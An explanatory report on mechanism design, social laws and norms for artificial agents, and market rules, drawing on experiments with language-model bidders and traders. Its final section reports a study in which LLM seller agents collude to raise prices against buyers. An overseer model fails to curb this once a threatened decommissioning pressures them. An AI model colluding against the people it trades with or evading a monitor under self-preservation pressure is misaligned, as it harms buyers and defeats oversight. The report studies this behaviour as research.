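Mechanism design removes the need for goodwill, but it still assumes a particular disposition. The proof for the second-price auction requires bidders to care only about their own payoffs. A spiteful Ben, who enjoys seeing Ann pay more, would bid just under 10 if he knew her value. The theory also assumes capability, because agents must know their values and find their best choice. (It further assumes that the designer can describe the possible outcomes in advance, unlike the parties to a contract that cannot name every contingency.)

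A dominant strategy can be hard to find. In a second-price auction, Ann, who values the item at 10, has to see that bidding 11 instead of 10 matters only if the highest rival bid lies between the two, in which case she overpays. She doesn't need this reasoning in an ascending clock auction. The price rises in steps, bidders decide at each one whether to stay or quit, and the last one left wins at the price where the last rival quit. Ann should stay until the price reaches 10, which gives the same result as an honest sealed bid.

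Li called a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where it departs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. When the clock shows 6, quitting gives Ann 0, and planning to stay until 10 gives her at least 0. Once the price passes 10, quitting gives 0 and staying can't give more. Under sealed bids, an honest bid of 10 fails this test because it might lose and give her 0, while a bid of 11 might win the slot for 1, a gain of 9. The honest bid fails even though it would also have won at a price of 1.

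A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy. Li proved that these strategies are exactly the ones an agent can recognise as dominant without reasoning case by case about what others might do. These mechanisms also protect against an untrustworthy organiser. In a sealed auction, the warehouse could read Ann's bid and invent a rival bid of 9.99. It could also invent a rival in a clock auction, but Ann's best plan would still be to stay until 10.

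Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction and half played ten rounds of the clock auction. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in the sealed auction and $3.19 in the clock auction. In the last five, the differences were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large compared with the winner's expected profit under honest bidding, which was about $4.

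A simpler task produced a similar contrast. Students ranked four money prizes, and a computer went through the students in order of a random priority score, giving each the highest-ranked prize left on their list. Listing the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, but 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had ranked honestly. When students instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, the figure was 7%. Inexperience and low stakes don't seem to explain the errors. In a single round with prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%.

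The clock auction differs from the sealed one in several ways, so its success does not show that Li's explanation is right. In *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) repeated the auction experiment and added formats between the two. Bidding improved when people saw a rising price and learned when rivals dropped out, but choosing step by step had no significant effect of its own. Obvious dominance depends on that step-by-step choice, so the evidence that clock auctions help people is stronger than the evidence that obvious dominance is the reason.

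Simplicity can also reduce welfare. In some sales of several items, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism reaches the highest possible welfare. According to Li, though, such a mechanism can always reach at least half of the highest expected welfare if the items are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent. Li's definition also leaves out how hard the rules are to read. A multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, since every question has a right answer, but it can still be hard.

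### Language models in truthful auctions

Language models differ greatly in how well they bid under the same truthful rule. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran second-price auctions among three copies of the same model, each told to maximise its expected profit. The average gap between bid and value, as a share of the average value, was 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, and 54.9% for the small model Llama-3-8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between 3% and 10%. The team estimated a gap of 5.6% for people from published summaries of experiments. People usually bid too much, while most of the models that erred bid too little. All the models had the same goal, so these differences probably reflect capability more than disposition.

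*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), by three of the same researchers, also compared sealed bids with a clock auction. It used models from 2024 and early 2025 because they could follow the rules but still made enough errors to study. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and the table gives the average of bid minus value.

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
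| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock auction helped the weakest bidder most. Bidders couldn't see when rivals dropped out, so seeing rivals leave can't explain the improvement. But clock auctions don't suit every model. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids.

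The short plans that the models wrote before bidding suggest why their sealed bids went wrong. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below value about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, and its average bid was 82% to 88% of value under all three rules. Charging the second-highest bid makes honest bidding optimal, but it did little to make GPT-4o bid honestly, apparently because its plans didn't depend on the payment rule.

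Explaining the rule helped in some cases. Zhu and colleagues added a short text explaining what happens after winning and losing, and that the bid does not determine the winner's payment. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29, although this narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction for the twenty prompts they tried. A prompt to consider what rivals would do, which is irrelevant to the best bid in this auction, raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

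More capable models had almost no errors left to correct under the standard description. The bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the same rule, describing the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly honest bids to an average error of $8.7, mainly because it derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction in many of its plans. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid honestly.

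## What if some agents break the norms?

A bidder in a second-price auction can lie about its value, but it can't take the goods without paying. Norms offer no such guarantee, because agents can break them. Early researchers on norms for artificial agents assumed that every agent would obey, and looked for the best norms under that assumption.

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a hypothetical building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to revise the plan whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but in a busy building they might have to do so at every step. A social law avoids both problems by forbidding certain actions in advance. If every robot keeps to the right, none of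 them meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

Formally, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action whenever a given condition holds. To judge a law, the designer lists the focal states, which are the situations an agent may need to move between, such as standing at one loading bay or another. The law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan guaranteed to reach any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail because it is too lax, so that others can block the agent, or too strict, so that the agent lacks the actions it needs.

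Shoham and Tennenholtz compared several traffic laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. The simplest makes every robot follow the same winding route through the whole grid. It prevents collisions even if the robots can't sense each other, but a robot may have to cross almost all *n*² squares to reach a neighbouring one. Another law sets up one-way lanes with priority rules at junctions and lets the robots choose their own routes. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip of *n* steps takes about 3*n* under this law. This law is better but needs more capable robots, because they must be able to sense others on adjacent squares.

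Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general: a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The search is hard because constraints interact. Forbidding an action can make one plan reliable but remove a step that another plan needs. If only a few transitions are possible from each state, the problem becomes tractable under three further conditions: the number of focal states is fixed, the plans are short, and each plan passes through a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any one of these three makes the problem NP-complete again. But the designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start work, so a slow search may be acceptable.

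### Two robots and a tunnel

Suppose two delivery robots, Red and Blue, travel between two halls connected by a one-lane tunnel. Each turn is long enough for one crossing, and one robot controls the tunnel during that turn. At the end of the turn, that robot can keep control or hand it over. The focal states are being in the north hall and being in the south hall.

Without a law, Red could keep the tunnel forever, so Blue has no plan guaranteed to get it across. A law against entering the tunnel would prevent crashes but strand both robots. A law against keeping the tunnel for a second turn is useful, because each robot then controls every other turn and can always cross within two turns. A robot with nothing to deliver hands the tunnel back.

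Other laws would work too. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing a useful law that constrains the agents as little as possible, which leaves them more room to adapt if their abilities or goals change. In the tunnel, the designer could let a robot keep control unless the other is waiting.

### Compliance as a choice

If rival firms own Red and Blue, each firm may prefer a robot that ignores the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable a society would be to such agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later noted that when each agent has a different designer, following some laws might be irrational.

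In *Normative System Games* (2007), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge therefore treat compliance as a move in a game. In their main example, two agents compete for one resource, which we can take to be the tunnel. The agent in control can keep the resource or give it away, and the norm forbids keeping it. Each agent has eight ranked goals, from possibly getting the resource at some point to always having it. Its payoff is the number of places it moves up this ranking compared with having no norm.

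| | Blue complies | Blue breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Red complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Red breaks the norm | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the norm, each robot is on rung 4, where getting the tunnel again is always possible but depends on the other robot letting go. If both comply, they reach rung 6, where each is certain to keep getting the tunnel back. If only Blue complies, Blue stays on rung 4 while Red reaches rung 7, because Red is certain to get the tunnel back and can then hold it for as long as it likes.

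Both robots prefer universal compliance to having no norm, but universal compliance is not a Nash equilibrium, because either robot can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking the norm. The other three cells are all equilibria. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a robot loses nothing by complying while the other breaks the norm, but it gains nothing either. (The numbers are ranks, so adding Red's to Blue's would be meaningless.)

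Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if universal compliance is an equilibrium. Such a norm can be unfair. For example, a norm that obliges only Red to hand over the tunnel is a Nash implementation, since Red is on rung 4 whether or not it obeys, and Blue is on rung 7. A computer can quickly check whether a given norm is a Nash implementation, but deciding whether a system has one is NP-complete, even with two agents.

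### Whose compliance is enough?

Some agents will break a norm even if it rewards compliance, for example because they missed the message announcing it or have a virus. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) study how much disobedience a norm can withstand. They call a group of agents sufficient if the norm achieves its objective whenever that group complies, whatever the others do. A group is necessary if the norm can achieve its objective only when all the group's members comply. The norm's resilience is the largest number of agents, whoever they are, that can break it without defeating the objective.

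In the tunnel example, the objective is for each robot to keep getting a turn. Either robot can prevent this by refusing to leave, so both are necessary and the resilience is 0. If three robots share two tunnels, one can occupy a tunnel forever and the other two can still take turns in the second. Two such robots would shut out the third, so the resilience is 1. With the extra tunnel, the norm works despite one selfish robot, though the robots themselves are no better.

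The example in *Robust Normative Systems* is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. One agent needs the printer and a PC, another the printer and a scanner, a third a scanner and a PC, and the fourth only a scanner. Under the norm, an agent must release everything once it has held all the items it needs at the same time. Both printer users must comply, because either could keep the only printer. At least one of the other two must also comply, or they could keep both scanners. Three compliant agents can therefore be enough, but only if they include both printer users, so the resilience is 0. If the first agent leaves, any two of the remaining three are enough and the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents need only a PC, it is 2.

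Checking whether a group is sufficient can be hard, because extra compliance sometimes defeats an objective. For instance, a designer may want some event to remain possible, and another agent's compliance may rule it out. If the objective must hold in every possible run, as in the tunnel, extra compliance can't defeat it, so the designer needs to check only the case in which the group complies and everyone else breaks the norm.

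### Barriers and sanctions

The tunnel's owner could avoid relying on either robot by installing a barrier that opens only for the robot whose turn it is. Making a norm impossible to break is called regimentation, and it turns the norm into part of the protocol. Regimentation is the main idea behind electronic institutions, which Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra and colleagues developed along with ISLANDER, a software tool for specifying them. An electronic institution divides an interaction into scenes, such as registration and bidding, and specifies who may send which messages in each. Software between the agents and the institution lets through only permitted messages, so a buyer's late bid has no effect.

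A barrier stops selfish, spiteful and incompetent robots equally well, but only when it can recognise and block what they do. It can't remove a robot that enters on its turn and then parks inside. Similarly, an electronic institution can block a message sent out of turn, but it can't generally stop an agent from lying when its turn comes. Regimentation also blocks justified breaches, such as a robot rushing through with a fire extinguisher.

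Agents may still break norms that are backed by sanctions. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that monitors behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience and then chooses a response. The system sanctions some disobedient agents but also records their disobedience as a sign that the norm may need reform. It sanctions trolls without letting them influence the norm.

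Whether a sanction deters a breach depends on the chance of detection. Suppose keeping the tunnel for an extra turn earns Red's owner a gain *g*, a camera detects the breach with probability *p*, and the owner then pays a fine *s*. The expected payoff from the breach is *g* − *ps*, compared with 0 for complying. A self-interested owner therefore complies if

*p* × *s* > *g*

If the gain is 10, the fine must be as follows.

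| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 10 |
| 50% | more than 20 |
| 10% | more than 100 |
| 1% | more than 1,000 |
| 0% | no fine is high enough |

In the last row, the owner gains 10 by breaking the norm whether the fine is 20 or 20 million, because it never has to pay. Very large fines are often impractical even when detection is possible. If the owner can pay at most 50, a detection rate of 20% or lower won't deter it. Ågotnes and colleagues add that penalties can be hard to impose in large, internet-like systems, for example across national borders. If the tunnel's owner can collect only half of its fines, each fine must be twice as high.

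Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. If the camera catches half of all breaches but also reports a compliant robot 30% of the time, complying has an expected cost of 0.3*s*. A breach then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must be above 50 to deter it. If the camera reports compliant and disobedient robots equally often, a fine has no deterrent effect.

The fine needed to deter a breach also depends on the agent's disposition, as it did with the spiteful prisoner. If the breach costs Blue's owner 10, the fine must be double when Red's owner counts that loss as a gain, but only half the one in the table when Red's owner gives the loss a weight of one half. Someone also has to monitor the tunnel and collect the fines, although in experiments some people punish others at their own expense.

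### Conventions without a designer

Shoham and Tennenholtz also suggested that agents might settle on a social law through trial and error when a designer can't compute one in advance. Interest in this later grew, and *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) described a shift in the field from a legal view of norms to an interactionist one.

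*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language models could develop a convention by themselves. Each experiment repeatedly paired 24 copies of the same model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. With each of the four models tested, the group still agreed on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

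Such a convention needs no enforcement, because an agent that chooses a different letter from the others loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. It is more like keeping to the right than handing over the tunnel, where an agent can gain by breaking the norm. The result is therefore evidence that language models can coordinate without a designer, but not that they would give up a gain for the group. According to the supplementary text, agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt the other player, even though they had nothing to gain from it.

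The group's choice could also differ from its members' individual preferences. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter, they chose M about 56% of the time because they didn't treat mirror-image histories alike. Later encounters reinforced this bias, so groups were more likely to settle on M.

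To test how stable the conventions were, the researchers added committed agents that always chose the other letter. With enough of them, the rest of the group switched. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. It ranged from 2% in Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% in Llama 2 70B (a majority of about 16 agents in a group of 24). Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Controlled experiments with people have suggested a threshold of about 25%. The comparison between models is imperfect because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others and their agents remembered three encounters instead of five.

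Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and know that repeating a successful choice is the best strategy, which would make agreement unsurprising. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, point out that if every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. When asked, every model they tested also assumed it faced a single opponent. And an agent that only repeated the winning letter would not switch when a committed minority appeared. These are good reasons to doubt that the models were replaying a known result, although training data may still have influenced how they responded to each encounter. Even so, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language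 models remain an unreliable substitute for people in social simulations.

The stability of these conventions depended heavily on the participants. All the groups played for the same payoffs, yet the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to two thirds. A designer can work out the tunnel norm's resilience from the number of robots and tunnels, but can't tell from the payoffs alone how much disruption one of these conventions can survive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found similar variation when they calculated thresholds for large groups of four other models. In one model's population, committed agents making up 3% of the group could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some conventions gave way without any committed agents, while others withstood a committed group of any size.

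## Can a market work well with unintelligent traders?

The best-known evidence that good rules can make up for poor participants comes from a market in which computer programs named prices at random. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, found that such programs could capture nearly all the possible gains from trade. They concluded that the market's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Critics reply that much of the efficiency came from the fact that the successful programs never traded at a loss.

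### The double auction

The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers can make offers to buy (bids) and sellers can make offers to sell (asks) at any time. A new bid must be higher than the best bid so far, and a new ask must be lower than the best ask. As soon as a bid equals or exceeds an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at the price of whichever offer came first. Major stock exchanges use versions of these rules. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people who trade this way, each knowing only their own value or cost, soon settle close to the competitive equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell.

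Suppose four buyers each want one unit, which they value at 100, 90, 70 and 50. Four sellers can each supply one, at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. At any price between 65 and 70, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. If those six trade, the total gain, or surplus, is

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 70 + 45 + 5 = 120

A fourth trade would reduce the total by 35, because the last buyer values the unit at 50 and the last seller's cost is 85. The highest possible surplus is therefore 120. Prices determine how the traders divide this surplus, but not its size.

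### Traders that name random prices

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), Shyam Sunder recalls how the experiment came about. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on trading programs, he taught a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students, mostly MBAs, first traded with each other by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They also asked him for a program to compete against, and he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. Its sellers asked a random price between their cost and 200, and its buyers bid a random price between 0 and their value. Prices were more erratic than among the students, but efficiency was virtually the same, at about 99%. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

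Gode and Sunder's published experiment compared three groups of traders. According to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), each market had 12 traders, split into buyers and sellers, and the experiment used five sets of values and costs. One group were graduate business students. The other two were programs that drew prices at random from 1 to 200 and neither remembered nor learned anything. Programs in one of these groups could not name a price at which they would lose money, while those in the other could name any price in the range.

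| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Business students | close to 99% |
| Random prices, no losses allowed | close to 99% |
| Random prices, losses allowed | no more than about 90% |

The example with four buyers and four sellers shows why the last group did worse. With enough time, traders that ignore their own losses will all trade, including the buyer who values the unit at 50 and the seller whose cost is 85. The surplus is then the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost, 310 − 225 = 85, or 71% of the maximum. A buyer who pays 150 for a unit worth 100 doesn't reduce the surplus by overpaying, because the buyer's loss is the seller's gain. The surplus falls only because units that cost more than they are worth are also traded.

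A ban on losses still allows trades that reduce the surplus below the full 120, so something else has to make those trades rare. For example, the buyer with a value of 50 might buy from the seller with a cost of 30. If the buyers with values of 100 and 90 then buy from the sellers with costs of 45 and 65, the buyer with a value of 70 gets nothing and the surplus is 100.

### How random bids sort the traders

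Even a random bid gives some information about the bidder's value if it can't exceed that value. For example, a buyer who values a unit at 100 sometimes bids 80, which a buyer who values it at 50 never does. A rule that favours the highest bid therefore tends to favour the buyer with the highest value, even though no one intends it.

Suppose a seller with no costs sells one unit to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 100, and a large crowd of others all value it at the same lower amount. The crowd is so large that someone in it will almost certainly bid close to that amount. The first buyer's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100.

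| Value to the crowd | Chance that one of them wins | Surplus lost if so | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 9 |

The larger the loss from selling to the wrong buyer, the less likely that buyer is to win. The average loss is never above 25, so efficiency is at least 75%, the same lower bound that Sunder gives. If the seller instead picked a buyer at random, someone in the crowd would almost always win, and efficiency could fall to nearly zero.

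Letting sellers name prices too raises the lower bound on efficiency to 81%, according to Sunder. To get the unit in a double auction, a low-value buyer must both outbid the high-value buyer and meet the seller's ask. Efficiency also rises when traders have time for more attempts. If a buyer with a value of 100 and a seller with no costs each name a random price between 0 and 100, the bid reaches the ask only half the time, so expected efficiency is 50% with one attempt and 97% with five.

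Another useful rule is to collect many offers before matching any, as a call market does. If a seller instead accepts the first bid that arrives, a low-value buyer can win by being quick. A call market avoids this but takes longer to reveal a price. These comparisons hold the random traders fixed and change the rules, so they provide more direct evidence that rules matter than the original experiment, which used a single rule and changed the traders.

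### Does the no-loss limit belong to the market?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses "market discipline" and treated it as part of the institution. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (an earlier version dates from 2007) that the ban is a property of the traders.

A market organiser has good reason to reject any bid that exceeds the money a buyer has brought, because she couldn't pay it. But Gode and Sunder's programs followed a different limit: they could not bid more than the unit was worth to the buyer. The first limit implies the second only if no buyer ever brings more money than the unit is worth to her. To ensure this, the organiser would have to find out each buyer's value, search her for extra cash and confiscate it, and she could still lie about her value. A buyer who has 200 but refuses to pay more than 50 for a unit worth 50 to her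 is exercising judgement.

This minimal judgement is individual rationality, here a property of the trader rather than the protocol. This gives the comparison between the two groups of programs almost the opposite meaning, since the rules were identical, the traders differed in one respect, and efficiency differed with them. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* makes the related argument that the constrained programs improve their position with every trade, and that at higher prices they buy less and sell more, as economic theory expects of rational traders.

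Sunder answers that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a market's budget and settlement rules. This is more convincing as a description of how little the traders need than as an account of where the condition comes from. Settlement rules eventually remove a trader that keeps losing money, but only after the losses have occurred. Sunder also writes that he and Gode assume traders have the judgement to avoid losses, which largely concedes that the condition comes from the traders. Software can block loss-making bids in a laboratory because the experimenter assigns the traders' values, but an ordinary exchange, which has no access to those values, can't do this.

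The original claim is partly right, because traders in this market don't need to maximise their profit, remember past prices or guess what others will do. But they do need to know what a unit is worth to them and to turn down bad deals. This takes little capability and only a weak form of self-interest, but it doesn't show that the market would work with any agents at all.

The result also depends on how many chances the traders get. In Gode and Sunder's market, a program whose bid fails can draw another. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these fresh draws and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. The continuous double auction still does better than other rules under which traders act in sequence. Learning sharply improves efficiency when traders can't keep redrawing, but slightly reduces it when they can.

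### Efficient trades at the wrong prices

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in the constrained market converged towards equilibrium, but Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this. In simulations of 150 trading periods, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in later periods of markets with people. The range of prices does tend to narrow towards the end of a period, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs have usually traded by then. But the wide swings return in the next period, when everyone starts again. Gjerstad and Shachat compare this to a wheat exchange where a contract costs $624 just after opening and $371 ten minutes later, with similar jumps every day.

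A simple form of learning removes most of the difference. In Gjerstad and John Dickhaut's model, a seller uses past offers and trades to estimate how likely each ask is to succeed, and chooses the ask with the highest expected gain. Buyers do the same with bids. The median standard deviation with these traders was 1.74, almost the same as with people.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can also differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory predicts the size of the gap. Suppose five sellers each have a cost of 50 and three buyers each value a unit at 100. With more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But a random seller is as likely to ask 90 as 51, and doesn't respond to being undercut. Trades take place anywhere between 50 and 100,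 so the average is above 50. Efficiency is still 100% once all three buyers have a unit, since every possible trade creates the same gain.

Cliff and Bruten gave the programs an elementary form of machine learning and got results significantly closer to those of people. Market rules can also make prices steadier. Ladley describes an experiment by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz in which the market stored several unfilled offers on each side instead of only the best one. Prices became less volatile as the number of stored offers rose from one to six, even though the traders still chose at random.

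### Why a market for private goods is not a social dilemma

A private good benefits only the person who gets it. If a buyer and a seller agree to trade one, both gain, and nobody else is harmed, except perhaps by missing that deal. Refusing losses therefore leads traders towards the outcome with the highest welfare, but away from it in a social dilemma.

Avoiding losses raised efficiency in the double auction, but it lowers efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who refuse to risk ending up with less than the 1 they started with will always defect, which gives an efficiency of 50%. Players who choose by tossing a coin reach each of the four outcomes equally often, which gives an average efficiency of 75%.

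Economic theory contains the same restriction. Gjerstad and Shachat point to a 1975 result by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, who studied agents that propose trades at random but never accept a loss. Under weak conditions, these agents eventually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, provided the economy has no externalities, which are effects on people outside the trade. Overgrazing a shared pasture is an externality, since each herder's extra animal leaves less grass for the others. The double auction is therefore good evidence that rules can replace much of agents' capability when their interests are already compatible, but it doesn't show that rules can make agents give something up for a group.

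### Five trading rules and four language models

Chupilkin's experiment with language models used the market of four buyers and four sellers described above. Besides the call market and the continuous double auction, the models traded under three more rules. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them. In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, each trader makes one proposal, and the pair trades if the buyer's proposal is at least as high as the seller's. Each combination of rule and model ran in ten separate markets of five periods. The table gives efficiency in per cent.

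| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

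The call market requires the least from its traders, who each state a price and leave the clearing rule to determine the trades. The two posted-price markets lost efficiency mostly through missed trades, with about 1.5 trades per period instead of three. Buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them, so the side that posted prices tended to give most of the gain to the other side.

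Random pairing limits the surplus from bargaining, however well the traders bargain. Even if every pair with something to gain traded, the average surplus would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum, because some high-value buyers would meet high-cost sellers. Gemini's 81.0% is close to that limit, while Sonnet's 33.2% is less than half of it.

The continuous double auction also differed from Gode and Sunder's version in that each agent had only one turn per period, so an agent whose offer was too cautious couldn't try again. The 71.5% result therefore doesn't contradict the 99% that random traders reached with many attempts.

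The variation among the 20 cells can be divided between the rules, the models and their interaction. This calculation is this report's, not Chupilkin's. The squared distances of the cells from the overall average of 69.8 add up to about 6,905. Replacing each cell with the average for its rule, so that only the differences between rules remain, reduces the sum to 2,234, or 32% of the total. Using the averages for the models instead gives 1,510, or 22%. The other 3,161, or 46%, is interaction, including any chance variation in the individual cells.

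These shares depend heavily on which rules and models the experiment happened to include, as the same calculation on parts of the table shows.

| Cells included | Rule | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Without Gemini | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Without the call market and bargaining | 3% | 51% | 46% |

Most of the interaction between rules and models comes from Gemini, which did best under the rules where the other models did poorly and worst under the rules where they did well. Excluding Gemini makes rules look almost twice as important as models. With the best and worst rules excluded, the choice of rule hardly matters on average, while the choice of model matters a great deal. Chupilkin reasonably concludes only that changing the rules affected results about as much as large differences between models did.

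This experiment also had the no-loss limit. The instructions told buyers not to bid above their value and sellers not to ask below their cost, and the software corrected any offer that broke the limit. This was possible because Chupilkin had assigned the values. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the five rules would work with models that accept bad deals. It also had no group of random traders, so it can't show how much of the call market's success required a language model.

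### When traders hold out for one more cent

A later experiment gave language models many more chances to trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreated one of Vernon Smith's markets with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Buyers' values and sellers' costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium, six units change hands at $2.00. Each experiment had five rounds of up to 300 turns, and in each turn the software let one randomly chosen agent make an offer. The instructions told agents not to trade at a loss, but the software didn't stop them. The table gives efficiency in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

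| Round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 83 | 47 |
| 2 | 86 | 70 | 59 |
| 3 | 89 | 66 | 56 |
| 4 | 89 | 58 | 36 |
| 5 | 91 | 72 | 67 |

The smallest model did best, and it was the only one whose prices moved steadily toward equilibrium. Even so, its prices in the last round were about three times as dispersed as those of Smith's human traders. Struski and colleagues didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of model size, and three models are too few to establish one.

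Struski and colleagues could see what went wrong with GPT-5.4, however. Its agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time and mostly refused to trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round, and the market needs six trades. Each agent protected its profit on a trade, but the trade often didn't happen. Gemini's agents accepted a gap of about $0.50 on average. Random traders are unlikely to get stuck like this, because their offers jump around instead of moving a cent at a time. A longer round or a rule requiring larger steps might have helped GPT-5.4 complete more trades, but Struski and colleagues tested neither.

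More sophisticated traders can also do better than random ones. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a market in which neighbours trade electricity, and found that language models traded more in the early rounds than bidders that chose at random. But when all the bidders were language models, sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium and took a growing share of the surplus.

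### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

A double auction contains a social dilemma, but only among traders on the same side. Sellers as a group can gain by keeping prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Firms that choose quantities instead of prices face a similar temptation. If sellers overcome this dilemma, buyers pay higher prices, so a good market rule should prevent such cooperation.

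In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. When GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other, the average price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 when they couldn't. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the price difference alone is weak evidence, but the sellers' written reasoning also showed more attempts to coordinate when they could message.

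The team then tested a rule change and added pressure on sellers, separately and together. The rule change added an overseer model that read the messages, and it came with a warning that colluding sellers would lose their licence. For the added pressure, the chief executive threatened in a message to decommission sellers that didn't keep their profit margins healthy.

| | No overseer | Overseer |
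|---|---|---|
| No message from the chief executive | $90.52 | $86.24 |
| Message from the chief executive | $96.26 | $96.16 |

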